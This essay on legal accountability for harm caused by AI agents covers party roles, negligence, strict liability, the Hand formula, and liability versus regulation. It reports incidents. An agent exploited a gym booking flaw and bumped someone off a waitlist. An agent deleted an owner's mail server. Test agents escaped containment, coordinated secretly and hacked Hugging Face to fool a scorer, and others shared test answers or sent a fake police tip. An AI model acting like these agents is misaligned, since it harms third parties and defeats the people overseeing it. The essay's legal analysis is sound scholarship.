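# Accountability for Harm from AI Agents: Regulation, Contracts and Courts

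## Who could answer for what an AI agent does

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or an email account, with limited direct supervision. People and companies use agents to book travel, write software, deal with customers and update business records. Agents also cause harm, sometimes to people who have never heard of them. Accountability for that harm is the duty to explain it, correct it and pay for it. A court cannot collect damages from software, and legal personhood for agents remains a proposal, so the duty has to fall on a person or an organisation, and there are usually several candidates.

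### What makes a system an agent

In *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 white paper from ChatGPT developer OpenAI, Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues treated "agenticness" as a matter of degree instead of drawing a sharp line between agents and other AI systems. They defined it as how far a system can "adaptably achieve complex goals in complex environments with limited direct supervision", and divided it into four components.

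Goal complexity is how hard the goal would be for a human, and how wide a range of goals the system can reach. A system that correctly answers analytical questions about both law and programming has greater goal complexity than a classifier that only sorts text into those two subjects. Environmental complexity is how many domains, parties and outside tools a task involves, and over how long a time. A program that plays any board game expertly handles more environmental complexity than one that plays only chess. Adaptability is how well the system copes with the unexpected. Old rule-based customer-service software is less adaptable than human staff. Independent execution is how much the system can do without a person stepping in, as with a car that can drive itself under certain conditions.

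In 2023 the authors thought GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, could complete only a limited range of real-world tasks. By contrast, *AI agent hacks gym booking system* (Sharma, 2026) relays a report by the Australian broadcaster ABC about an August 2026 incident involving Andrew, who works at an Australian AI company. Andrew asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent program running on Anthropic's model Claude, to book a place in a popular morning gym class. The agent found a flaw in the gym's booking software and used it to reserve classes months earlier than the software normally allowed. It also removed another person from a waitlist, which Andrew had never asked for. The goal was trivial, but the other components were not, because the agent was working in a live system that belonged to someone else, got round an obstacle by a method nobody had suggested, and went further than its instructions.

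The research group METR tracks the length of tasks that AI models can complete, measured by how long a person would take to do them. According to the forum analysis *METR Time Horizons*, that length was growing about tenfold a year by early 2026, compared with roughly threefold a year before 2024.

For questions of blame, a slightly older list is more useful than OpenAI's. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, name four properties that raise a system's agency, particularly in combination:

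- underspecification: the system can reach a goal without concrete instructions on how to reach it;
- directness of impact: its actions affect the world with no human in between;
- goal-directedness: it behaves as if its makers had built it to achieve a particular measurable objective;
- long-term planning: it makes decisions that depend on one another over time, or predictions that reach far ahead.

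A researcher who uses a search engine for a literature review types the queries, opens the papers, follows the bibliographies and writes the review. A more agentic system takes only the topic and returns the review, so the researcher no longer chooses which papers to include. A factory robot may run for weeks without an operator and still have no agency in this sense, because it does only what its makers programmed it to do.

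Some people object to calling software an "agent" because it could let companies escape responsibility. Chan and colleagues take this worry seriously, and they quote two scholars, Johnson and Verdicchio, who hold that designers control the behaviour of the computer systems they design. Chan and colleagues reply that nobody fully controls what these systems do but humans are still responsible for it, much as an employer can be liable for careless hiring without having directed the employee's every move. That seems right, but it doesn't settle which human is responsible.

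### The parties

Shavit and colleagues divide the work of making and using an agent among three main parties. The model developer trains the underlying model, which sets its general abilities and behaviour. The deployer builds and runs the larger system on top of the model, choosing its tools, permissions and standing instructions. The user starts a particular agent and gives it its task. The other parties are the compute provider, which operates the chips the agent runs on, and third parties, who deal with the agent or are harmed by it without having a contract with anyone who built, deployed or used it.

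| Party | What it controls | In the gym case |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Training, and so the model's general behaviour | Anthropic |
| Deployer | Tools, permissions, standing instructions | OpenClaw's developers, and arguably Andrew |
| User | The task, and how closely anyone watches | Andrew |
| Compute provider | The machines, including the power to switch them off | Whoever hosted the model and the agent |
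| Third party | The systems the agent touches, or nothing at all | The gym, its software supplier, the person on the waitlist |

Andrew appears twice because a private person who runs OpenClaw takes on part of a job that a company would otherwise do. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), who built their own test agents with OpenClaw, explain in *Agents of Chaos* that people run the program on their own devices, connect it to a model of their choice and decide what it may access.

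A company can also hold more than one role, or share a role with another company. Shavit and colleagues describe a scheduling assistant built on OpenAI's service. OpenAI is the model developer because it trained the model. It is also a deployer because it ran the infrastructure that connected the model to its tools. A second firm is a deployer too, because it built the interface, wrote the instructions and supplied the email template for invitations. Had that firm trained the model further on its own data, it would also have shared the developer's role. Shavit and colleagues leave open how to divide duties between firms that share a role, and they warn against assigning blame by role alone. For example, more of the responsibility may rest with the doctor who uses a diagnostic agent when a hospital deploys it, but with the company when it sells the agent to the public as a personal diagnostic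 tool.

Commercial agents differ greatly in how much of the system one firm controls. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) documents 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025. With ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI controls the model and the software around it, and can see how customers use the agent. With Breeze, an agent builder from the business-software firm HubSpot, OpenAI supplies the models, HubSpot supplies the platform and templates, and the customer fills in the templates and sets the events that trigger the agent. HubSpot cannot foresee every use, and the customer cannot inspect the model. Such split control is common, since most agents in the index rely on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, and only the large AI companies and Chinese developers run their own.

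The compute provider, the company running the machines an agent uses, may be able to stop an agent that is doing damage when its user cannot or will not. Shavit and colleagues suggest that a deployer or compute provider that could have halted serious ongoing harm might bear some of the responsibility. But to act in time, the provider would need to know roughly what its customers are running, which would reduce their privacy.

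### Why blame scatters

Many parties shape what an agent does, so there is rarely one obvious party who could have prevented a harm. In OpenAI's white paper, Shavit and colleagues imagine an agent that buys its user an unwanted plane ticket, which four different parties could have stopped. Shapira and colleagues report a real case from a laboratory, where twenty researchers spent two weeks probing agents that had email accounts and broad access to their own machines. One agent deleted its owner's entire mail server at someone else's request, without the owner's knowledge. The researchers list five candidates for fault: the person who made the request, the agent, the owner who had set no access controls, the framework's developers who had allowed unrestricted access, and the model's provider, whose training had left the model open to this kind of pressure. Even if the agent is excluded, each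 of the other four can still blame the remaining three. Shavit and colleagues also warn against the opposite mistake of blaming one party for something it could not reasonably have prevented.

No one chose the harmful act, either. In *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, Farrar (2026) describes MyCity, a chatbot that New York City launched in 2024 to advise small businesses. It told owners that they could take a cut of their workers' tips and sack employees for reporting sexual harassment. The model generated these answers; nobody at City Hall wrote them. MyCity only gave advice, which a shopkeeper could have doubted, but an agent with the same fault and a connection to the payroll system would have taken the tips. In terms of Chan and colleagues' properties, underspecification means that nobody chooses the act, and directness of impact means that nobody has a chance to catch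 it before it takes effect.

Evidence of what happened can also be hard to obtain. Jordi Weinstock of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, whom Farrar interviewed, describes one agent dividing a task among thousands of subagents, after which no human can easily reconstruct who did what. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, a May 2026 paper, similarly argues that harm arises from long sequences of steps across developers, platforms and deployers, which auditing each component separately will not reveal. Many products also keep or show few records. Staufer and colleagues found public documentation of detailed action traces for only 10 of the 30 agents, and 12 offered no usage monitoring beyond, at most, a notice when the user hit a limit. Six presented themselves to websites as ordinary human traffic. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its web requests cryptographically, so that a site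 could check where they came from. Questioning the agent afterwards is a poor substitute for records because, as Shavit and colleagues note, it is likely to make up its reasons.

In August 2026 the law professor Anat Lior argued in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* that courts do not always need evidence from inside an AI system. If a self-driving car runs a red light, a court can reasonably infer fault from that alone. This inference is strongest when the harmful act is obvious and the responsible party is easy to identify, and weaker when the dispute is about which of four companies caused the act.

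Finally, the victim may be a stranger who, unlike a dissatisfied customer, has no contract to sue on. The person on the gym's waitlist had no agreement with Andrew, Anthropic or OpenClaw's developers, and had no way of knowing that an agent was involved. Shavit and colleagues propose giving each running agent an identifier that leads back to its user, which a bank or website could demand before dealing with the agent. They concede that this doesn't help people who never get the chance to ask for the identifier, such as the target of a hacking tool that an agent helped write.

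### A principle and three routes

The white paper's one firm principle is that at least one human entity should be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm that an agent causes. A "human entity" can be a corporation; the term excludes only an AI system on its own. "Direct" excludes wider effects such as lost jobs, which the paper treats separately. The paper's reason for the principle is that people don't have much incentive to take precautions if nobody will have to pay for the harm.

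The principle requires only that somebody answer for the harm. A law that made users answer for all of it would satisfy the principle, as would a law that made model developers do so. To choose between parties, the paper proposes that society agree on baseline practices for each role and then, after an accident, look for whoever departed from them in a way that let the harm happen. But an agent will sometimes do damage even though every party followed the agreed practices, and the paper acknowledges that developers cannot guarantee a model's behaviour in advance. The method then finds nobody at fault, although the principle requires somebody to answer. The paper does not claim to solve this problem. It says its authors did "not yet have strong recommendations" on how to structure accountability and hoped to start a public discussion.

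Accountability is harder still when an agent has no owner within reach. Farrar reports that Weinstock and two Harvard colleagues, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain, borrow from medieval English animal law to sort AI systems by how dangerous they are and whether anyone can answer for them. In their scheme, most systems resemble dogs, mild or fierce, whose owners are liable for what they do. Dangerous systems beyond anyone's control are wolves, which medieval communities set out to eliminate. Shavit and colleagues would settle in advance how far developers, deployers and users must answer for an agent even after losing control of it, which would give them a reason to keep control.

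The white paper names three areas, each with its own vocabulary, where its practices might take legal form: courts' standards of care, contracts, and regulation of how companies develop agents.

Courts mostly rely on negligence, which is liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. They judge a party's conduct against the standard of care, meaning what a reasonable party in the same role would have done. A shop that ignores repeated complaints that its agent is emailing customers' addresses to strangers is probably negligent. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, identify two forms of negligence that suit delegation well: choosing an agent without checking that it is fit for the job, and failing to supervise it afterwards.

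Under strict liability, a party pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, as a demolition firm does when its blast breaks the neighbours' windows. Applied to agents, this would fill the gap in the white paper's method, because it covers harm that happens without anyone being careless. According to Axios, whether to apply it is a core dispute. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that American courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law if the courts regard AI as socially useful. Victims would then have to prove carelessness in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards, while the norms for all of these are still forming. Gabison and Xian set out arguments on both sides. Users are badly placed to spot a defect in an agent and often could not fix it if they did, which favours holding the provider liable. Providers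 answer that they cannot foresee what customers will do with an agent, so they cannot calculate the size of the risk.

Product liability makes a maker responsible for harm from a defective product. American law recognises three kinds of defect: in the design (every kettle of one model has a handle that overheats), in the manufacture (one kettle leaves the factory cracked) and in the warnings (the instructions omit a danger). A victim can claim against any business in the supply chain, which would help the stranger on the waitlist. The liability is usually strict, although design cases often depend on whether a safer alternative existed, which is close to asking whether the maker took enough care. It is debatable whether an agent is a product. Software has features of both goods and services, and Gabison and Xian think that greater autonomy makes agents more like services, for which negligence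 is the usual rule.

Under vicarious liability, one party pays for wrongs done by another acting for it. If a delivery driver knocks down a cyclist on the job, the employer pays, even if it hired and trained the driver carefully. The rule depends partly on the employer's control over the work and generally does not cover independent contractors. It fits software only loosely, because legal agency requires both sides to agree and, as Gabison and Xian observe, current AI agents cannot do so.

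Contracts let the parties divide the loss among themselves. An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses or legal liability. For example, a vendor might promise to cover any damages that a clinic using its booking agent owes to patients. Insurance moves the same risk to an insurer for a premium, and terms of use can shift it to the user. Gabison and Xian cite the economist Ronald Coase for the view that private bargaining is often the best way to allocate such risks, provided that legislators and courts have first made clear who is liable when there is no agreement. But the patient is not a party to these contracts, which only settle whether the clinic or the vendor bears the loss, and an indemnity is worthless if the vendor has no money to pay it.

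Prior regulation applies before or during development and release, whether or not harm follows. Drivers, for example, must pass a test to get a licence, and driving without one is an offence even if the journey ends safely. A comparable rule for agents might require developers to test a model before release and fine those that don't. The EU's AI Act already gives separate duties to providers, deployers, importers and distributors of AI systems. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) argues that the difficulty now is making such scattered, role-by-role duties work along a whole supply chain. A fine can deter violations, but it goes to the state, so the victim still needs a claim against someone to get compensation.

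The United States currently relies mainly on the courts. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House prefers lawsuits to new rules as a way to keep AI safe, but that legal experts doubt existing law covers agents that go rogue. *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026), published in December, still finds essential gaps in liability, especially for model developers.

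## The unwanted plane ticket: how a rule changes what each party does

Shavit and colleagues give an example of a harm that any of four parties could have prevented. A user who does not live in Japan asks an AI agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late to get a refund. The developer could have trained a more reliable model, for example one that assumes by default that users would rather not spend money. The deployer could have blocked any purchase the user had not approved. The user could have refused to let an unreliable agent spend money, and the airline could have demanded confirmation from a human.

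Shavit and colleagues want accountability allocated in the way that reduces harm most efficiently. Whether a rule does that depends on what precautions cost and who gains by taking them. The white paper gives no figures, so the numbers in this example are invented.

Suppose the ticket costs $1,200 and the agent makes this mistake once in 5,000 purchases. The expected loss is $1,200 ÷ 5,000, or $0.24 per purchase. A confirmation prompt costs the deployer $0.05 per purchase, including the cost of annoying customers, and prevents 80% of the errors. Better training costs the developer $0.10 per purchase and prevents 50%.

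| Precaution | Cost of precaution | Expected loss that remains | Total per purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $0 | $0.24 | $0.24 |
| Training alone | $0.10 | $0.12 | $0.22 |
| Prompt alone | $0.05 | $0.048 | $0.098 |
| Both | $0.15 | $0.024 | $0.174 |

The "both" row assumes that the prompt still catches 80% of the errors that remain after training. The prompt alone is the best arrangement. Training would be worth buying if there were no prompt, but with the prompt in place, it costs ten cents to save 2.4 cents. The best arrangement isn't the safest, and it still produces an unwanted ticket about once in 25,000 purchases.

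### The cheapest cost avoider

Suppose first that the parties cannot make deals with one another. If the deployer bears the loss, it adds the prompt, because $0.098 is less than $0.24. If the developer bears the loss, it cannot add a prompt to another firm's product, so it pays for training, because $0.22 is still less than $0.24. The deployer does nothing, and the total is more than twice what it would be with the prompt. If the user bears the loss, neither company gains by acting. The user can stop delegating purchases, but will do so only if the agent's help is worth less than $0.24 per purchase.

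The legal scholar Guido Calabresi drew a general rule from this kind of comparison in 1970. As Schäfer and Schönenberger (1998) explain it, when bargaining in advance is too expensive, courts should place the loss on whoever could have avoided the accident at the lowest cost. This "cheapest cost avoider" may be the injurer, the victim or a third party, and in the ticket case it is the deployer.

A party that cannot see the danger is a poor candidate for liability. *Operational Agency* (2026) considers agents that set up sub-agents the user cannot observe. It argues that the user's failure to step in should not relieve the developer of liability, because that failure is a foreseeable result of the developer's design.

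Calabresi's rule assumes that either party could prevent the accident alone, as Shavell (2005) points out in *Liability for Accidents*, a survey of the economics of liability. This limitation matters for agents, because often the best result needs some care from both parties. If training cost $0.02 instead of $0.10, the cheapest arrangement would be training plus the prompt, at $0.094, but a rule that made only the deployer pay would never produce the training. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa, in *Least-Cost Avoidance*, also find that when either of two parties could prevent an accident, the rule is not always the best way to prevent it cheaply.

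Sharing the loss equally can be worse than making one party bear it all. If the developer, deployer, user and airline each bear a quarter of the $1,200, whatever precautions they took, the deployer's expected share is $0.06 per purchase. A prompt would save the deployer 80% of that, or $0.048, but costs $0.05, so the deployer leaves it out. The developer has even less reason to pay for training. Leaving aside any check by the airline, nobody takes precautions, and the total goes back to $0.24. Schäfer and Schönenberger explain more generally that a party that saves only a fraction of the loss it prevents will take too little care.

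### If the parties can bargain

In *The Problem of Social Cost*, Coase (1960) disputes the assumption that the law has to find the right party. He imagines a rancher whose cattle stray onto a neighbouring farmer's land. A third steer would destroy another $3 of crops. If the rancher is liable, keeping that steer costs him $3 in damages. If he is not liable, the farmer would pay him up to $3 to get rid of it, so he gives up that $3 by keeping it. Either way, he keeps the steer only if it is worth more than $3 to him after his other costs, so the herd ends up the same size.

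The same thing happens with the plane ticket. A developer who bears the loss would pay the deployer up to $0.172 to add the prompt, because the prompt would cut the developer's costs from $0.22 to the $0.048 of loss that remains. The deployer would accept anything above $0.05. A user who bears the loss would pay up to $0.192.

| Who bears the loss | No bargaining | Cheap bargaining |
|---|---|---|
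| Developer | Developer trains; total $0.22 | Developer pays for a prompt and skips training; total $0.098 |
| Deployer | Deployer adds a prompt; total $0.098 | The same |
| User | Neither company acts; total $0.24 | User pays for a prompt; total $0.098 |

The rule still determines who ends up poorer, which the totals don't show. Coase also argued that harm is reciprocal, because protecting one party burdens another. For example, a prompt protects the one buyer in 5,000 whose agent is about to make the mistake, but it interrupts the other 4,999.

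The right-hand column is realistic for developers and deployers, because they already have contracts with each other and a clause that costs thousands of dollars to negotiate can cover millions of purchases. A single user will not bargain over a few cents, but buyers can get a similar result by choosing between products. The full price of a product to a customer is its market price plus the customer's expected accident losses. An agent with a prompt costs $0.05 more and saves $0.192, so well-informed buyers would prefer it. But Shavell shows that if buyers cannot tell one deployer's error rate from another's, a careful firm cannot charge more for its care, and without liability no firm takes any. Strangers, such as the person removed from the gym waitlist, cannot bargain for a safer agent because they don't know in advance who will injure them.

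### The Hand formula

In *AI Agents & Liability*, Pan, Swaroop and colleagues look to tort law, the law of compensation for wrongs, to determine who is best able to prevent the harm and what duty of care is reasonable. Calabresi's rule addresses the first question. For the second, American courts have a well-known formula that comes from a case about a barge.

In January 1944 the *Anna C*, loaded with flour, lay at a crowded New York pier. A deckhand from a tug and a harbour master employed by the company that had chartered it adjusted the barge's mooring lines badly, and six barges drifted off together. A tanker's propeller made a hole in the *Anna C*. Two tugs with pumps were close by and could have kept it afloat, but nobody was aboard to notice the leak, because the barge's attendant had left 21 hours earlier. In the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), Judge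 Learned Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on three things: the probability *P* of an accident, the size *L* of the loss and the burden *B* of adequate precautions. An owner who omits a precaution is negligent if

*B* < *P* × *L*.

The appeals court held, without putting figures into the formula, that it was fair to require an attendant during daylight working hours in a busy wartime harbour. It divided the loss from the sinking equally between the barge's owner, the tug's owner and the charterer.

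Schäfer and Schönenberger apply the formula at the margin, so a court compares the cost of an extra precaution with the extra loss it would prevent. Leaving out the prompt is then plainly negligent, because the prompt costs $0.05 and saves $0.192. Training costs the developer $0.10. It saves $0.12 if there is no prompt, so leaving it out is negligent, but only $0.024 if there is one, so leaving it out is reasonable. A court therefore cannot set the developer's standard of care without deciding what it may expect of deployers. If it judged each firm as though the other would do nothing, it would require both precautions and raise the total from $0.098 to $0.174.

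Negligence avoids the problem with equal shares. A party that takes due care is not liable, so a deployer that expects the others to be careful can expect to owe the whole $1,200 if it is careless. Shavell therefore finds negligence better than strict liability when several injurers act independently and would otherwise divide the damages.

Under strict liability a court needs to measure only the harm, but under negligence it must also work out the right level of care and what the defendant did. Calabresi and Hirschoff argued that their own strict liability test, which draws on the idea of the cheapest cost avoider, was superior to Hand's. Shavell adds that firms tend to take more care than they should when they are unsure how a court will judge them. A nervous deployer might require users to approve every step. Shavit and colleagues worry that users faced with many approvals will become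 a "rubber stamp", in which case the prompt would no longer catch 80% of unwanted purchases.

Deployers may find it hard to argue that they could not have foreseen the harm. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a deployer knows or ought to know that such harm can happen, because there are published incidents of agents exceeding their instructions and taking irreversible actions.

### How much of an activity

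So far negligence and strict liability lead to the same precaution. They differ in who pays for the accidents that happen anyway. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) uses the example of drivers. A careful driver who hits a pedestrian owes nothing under negligence, so the driver ignores the risk to pedestrians when deciding whether to go for a drive on a whim. Under strict liability the driver counts that risk as a cost and drives less. Taxi fares also rise under strict liability to cover the expected harm, so people take fewer rides.

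Suppose an agent's mistakes fall on strangers, and one of its purchases is worth $0.07 to the user and the deployer together. Under negligence, the deployer adds the $0.05 prompt, owes nothing more, and goes ahead with the purchase for a gain of $0.02, while strangers lose an average of $0.048. Under strict liability, the deployer also pays for that loss, so the purchase costs $0.098 in all. That is more than it is worth, so it doesn't happen, which is the better result. If the victims are instead customers who understand the risk, they take the expected loss into account themselves, but if they underestimate it, they buy too much.

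People who have to pay for an agent's accidents may give it fewer tasks, or none, even if they could not have made a particular task safer. This qualifies the argument in *How to Count AIs* (2026) that holding a human responsible for an agent deters nothing when preventing the harm was impracticable.

Strict liability has a similar weakness on the victim's side. Even if careless victims lose their claim, victims have no reason to limit how often they expose themselves to the risk, so in Shavell's example pedestrians walk too much. Shavell proves that no liability rule based only on the parties' levels of care and the harm done can lead both sides to choose the right levels of care and activity. The choice of rule therefore depends on whose activity is more important to limit.

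### When the harm is larger than the firm

For every rule above, we have assumed that the party who owes the $1,200 can pay it. Now suppose, again with invented figures, that a firm's agents have a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $50 billion in harm, and that a precaution costing $20 million a year would remove the risk. The expected harm is $50 million a year, so the precaution is worth taking.

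The firm has assets of $5 billion, which is the most it can lose if the worst happens, so its expected payment is $5 billion ÷ 1,000, or $5 million a year. It will not spend $20 million to save $5 million. Economists call such a firm judgment-proof, and on these figures any firm with less than $20 billion would make the same choice. Switching to a negligence rule doesn't help here, because the firm would rather be negligent and accept a 1-in-1,000 chance of bankruptcy each year.

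A negligence rule would help in some cases. If the same $20 million precaution removed only half of the risk, only firms with more than $40 billion would take it under strict liability, since they would still have to pay for the remaining accidents. Under negligence, a firm that took the precaution would owe nothing, so the threshold would stay at $20 billion.

The firm also will not choose to insure itself fully, because a fair premium for $50 billion of cover is $50 million a year, and most of that would pay for losses the firm would not bear if it were uninsured. A legal cap on damages weakens incentives in much the same way as a shortage of assets.

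Shavell lists several remedies, including compulsory insurance, minimum asset requirements, criminal penalties and liability for a second party that has some control over the one causing the harm. Another is a tax equal to the expected harm. A firm with $5 billion cannot pay $50 billion after a disaster, but it can pay $50 million a year, and it would take the $20 million precaution to avoid the tax. The state can also order the precaution directly.

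### Liability or regulation: four factors

*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell 1983, published in a law journal in 1984) identifies four factors for deciding whether the state should wait for harm and let victims sue or give orders in advance. Shavell's 2005 survey explains which approach most of these factors favor.

| Factor | Favours liability when | Favours regulation when |
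|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the risk | The parties know more than the state about the danger and the cost of reducing it | The state knows more |
| Ability to pay | The injurer's assets cover the harm | The harm exceeds the injurer's assets |
| Chance of escaping suit | Victims can identify the injurer and have enough at stake to sue | Victims cannot trace the harm, or each loses too little |
| Administrative cost | Harm is rare, so few cases arise | Compliance is cheap to check, or suits would be endless |

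In the plane ticket case, liability has an advantage over regulation because the deployer knows what a prompt costs and how often its agent errs, while a regulator might guess wrong and require training as well. The deployer can also afford to pay damages. The weakness of liability is that the deployer may never be sued, because few people will hire a lawyer over $1,200. Shavell cites estimates that the liability system spends a dollar or more on administration for every dollar a victim receives. If fewer than about 26% of victims recovered their money, the deployer's expected saving from the prompt would fall below the prompt's $0.05 cost, and the deployer would leave it out. Courts can correct for this by raising damages, to four times the loss if one victim in four recovers. But someone must first find the deployer, which is harder when an agent passes for ordinary human traffic.

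In the $50 billion case, ability to pay is a strong reason for regulation. Knowledge is probably a reason against it, since a developer understands its own model better than an official does. The effect of administrative cost is less clear. Courts cost nothing in the 999 years out of 1,000 without a disaster, while inspectors must work every year. But inspecting a handful of large developers is inexpensive compared with an expected harm of $50 million a year.

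The four factors may favor different tools, and a society can use both liability and regulation. In Shavell's (1984) *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, regulators lack perfect information, and injurers may escape suit or be unable to pay. Neither tool alone produces the right level of risk in that model, and using both is generally better. Shavell also thought societies had broadly chosen sensibly by leaving ordinary accidents mainly to the courts and regulating serious hazards to health and the environment. The four factors, together with the effect on how much of an activity takes place, give a test for any incident or bill involving agents.

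### Where the model fails for agents

The arithmetic depends on probabilities that nobody knows. If the agent bought the wrong ticket once in 50,000 purchases instead of once in 5,000, the prompt would save about two cents, less than the five cents it costs. The break-even point is about one error in 19,200 purchases. For the $50 billion disaster, the break-even point is a yearly chance of 1 in 2,500, and I doubt that anyone could show whether the true chance for a new kind of system was above or below that.

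Errors compound over long tasks, as Shavit and colleagues note, so testing doesn't settle how likely an agent is to fail. An agent with a 1% chance of failing at each step will fail at least once in a 100-step task about 63% of the time. Under strict liability, the court doesn't have to estimate these probabilities, but the firm still does when it decides how careful to be.

The model also treats each mistake as a separate event. In *Insuring emerging risks from AI*, Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024) warn that, because there are only a few frontier developers, the failure of a single AI model may harm many applications. Suppose agents built on one AI model make 5 million purchases a day. If one purchase in 5,000 is a mistake, they buy about 1,000 unwanted tickets a day, and the deployers can absorb the $1.2 million in losses. Now suppose the agents err only on one day in 5,000, when a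 faulty update makes every purchase an unwanted ticket. The average loss per purchase is still $0.24, but $6 billion in losses falls on a single day, and many of the firms that owe it will be judgment-proof. Insurers struggle to cover losses that occur together, and Weil and colleagues think AI catastrophes costing hundreds of billions of dollars may test the limits of what insurers can cover.

Precautions can fail together too. If training removed only errors that the prompt would have caught anyway, having both would cost $0.198 per purchase instead of $0.174. Shavit and colleagues describe a worse version, in which a malicious instruction hijacks an agent and then the AI system meant to monitor it.

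Finally, money can replace a plane ticket, but it cannot replace a family's only photographs, undo the leak of a medical history or restore a life. Such losses have no market price, so courts are likely to misjudge them. Shavell notes that damages for a death tend to be based on lost earnings, so they are low for children and the elderly, and a firm that expects to pay too little will take too little care. He suggests making the firm pay a fine to the state in addition to compensating the victim. That would correct the firm's incentives if it could afford the fine.

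## The Hugging Face breach and the bill to extend hacking law to agents

In the plane ticket example, a company had already sold the agent and a customer was using it. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was still testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Hugging Face had no part in the test. The break-in exposed a gap in the main American hacking law, and in October two senators proposed a bill to close it.

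### The breach

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, using a set of cybersecurity problems called ExploitGym. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has since released, and an internal-only research prototype, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. OpenAI gave the agents a lot of time and ran them without safeguards like those on its public products. A few of the problems may have no solution, and OpenAI concluded from its own investigation that this seems to have pushed the agents towards cheating.

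The agents got out of the test environment and onto the internet. The core of the attack on Hugging Face began on 8 July and peaked between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI later asked two research firms, METR and Redwood Research, to study that week. The firms identified 1,200 agents that had exchanged 70,000 messages on an improvised message board, which nobody at OpenAI had approved. About 700 of these agents joined the attack. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. Press accounts had assumed that they wanted the test answers, but METR and Redwood found that the agents could already produce answers and spent nearly all their effort on making the scorer accept them as honest work.

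According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the intruders reached a limited set of internal datasets and several of the company's credentials. Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with the public models on its site. It rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the credentials, brought in outside forensic specialists and reported the intrusion to law enforcement. It did not yet know whose agents had broken in.

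OpenAI also didn't know at first that its own agents were responsible. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruders had accessed OpenAI's data. An internal alarm went off on 19 July, staff found evidence on 20 July that the intruders were OpenAI's agents, and the company admitted it publicly the next day. In its report of 26 August, OpenAI conceded that "some early signals" could have triggered an earlier response.

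Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI to publish the details and to provide $100 million of computing for cyber defence, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. Hugging Face has chosen not to sue. OpenAI says it now watches its test agents more closely and has strengthened their isolation from the internet. Two House members responded within days with a bill on shutdown powers.

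Other incidents soon came to light. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising reporting by MIT Technology Review, reports that outside researchers caught OpenAI agents using a German wiki and the coding platform RubyGems to share test answers in May, two months before the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had disclosed neither case. Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude hacked into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises, and Google confirmed that its model Gemini had hacked other companies. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) also names Meta as a company whose models have carried out such hacks. Nextgov/FCW, which published *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026), reported in September that OpenAI agents had accessed data from the Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission and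 had tried to hack the Education Department's website.

In October Anthropic disclosed that its models had sent a fake tip to the police during testing. The White House's Super Intelligence Force then told AI companies to report incidents with their models and repair any harm. It warned that it would not tolerate "delayed notification" (quoted in Stanciuc).

### The missing intent

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal criminal hacking law, applies to people who access a computer without authorization or go beyond the access they have. According to the Justice Department guidance that Johnson quotes, prosecutors must be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorized.

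A company has no mind of its own, so American courts attribute to it the intent of employees who act on its behalf. If an OpenAI engineer had broken into Hugging Face to improve a test score, prosecutors could have charged the engineer and perhaps the company too. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, said that if the words "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee" in the published accounts of the breach, they would read like an indictment that contained the defendant's confession. But no employee planned the break-in or asked for it, so a court would have no human intent to attribute to OpenAI.

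Proving that OpenAI had been reckless would not solve this problem, because the part of the Act that punishes reckless damage to a computer applies only when the defendant got into the computer intentionally. Leonard Bailey, who once headed a cybersecurity unit at the Justice Department, told Johnson that he would not look to the current Act for a charge over these hacks.

Elimu Kajunju, a technology lawyer at the firm Rimon Law, reads the existing law more broadly. On this view, only the first company whose agents hacked somebody could say it hadn't known they were capable of it, and after several incidents any company that runs similar tests acts knowingly. This is a good argument that later tests were reckless, but a weaker one that the access was intentional, because knowing that agents sometimes break into computers is different from knowing that they are breaking into a particular one.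 OpenAI, for example, learned about the Hugging Face breach a week late.

The legal gap exists only when an agent hacks without being asked to. When a criminal sends an agent to attack a company, the criminal's own intent satisfies the law's intent requirement. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warned in comments relayed by Stanciuc that an agent might do something a person could be prosecuted for, "and yet no one could be liable under current law." The breach supports his warning for criminal law, but in civil law the lack of liability is only a possibility, because Hugging Face had at least an arguable claim.

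### What the victim could have tried

That claim would have been for negligence, so Hugging Face would have had to show that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care in running its test. The evidence for this is fairly good. OpenAI was testing hacking ability, so an escape was foreseeable. Its monitoring failed to alert the researchers running the evaluation, and its own report mentions early signals that went unanswered. Closer monitoring also seems cheap compared with the likely cost of a break-in at a platform that much of the AI industry uses, which counts against OpenAI under the Hand formula.

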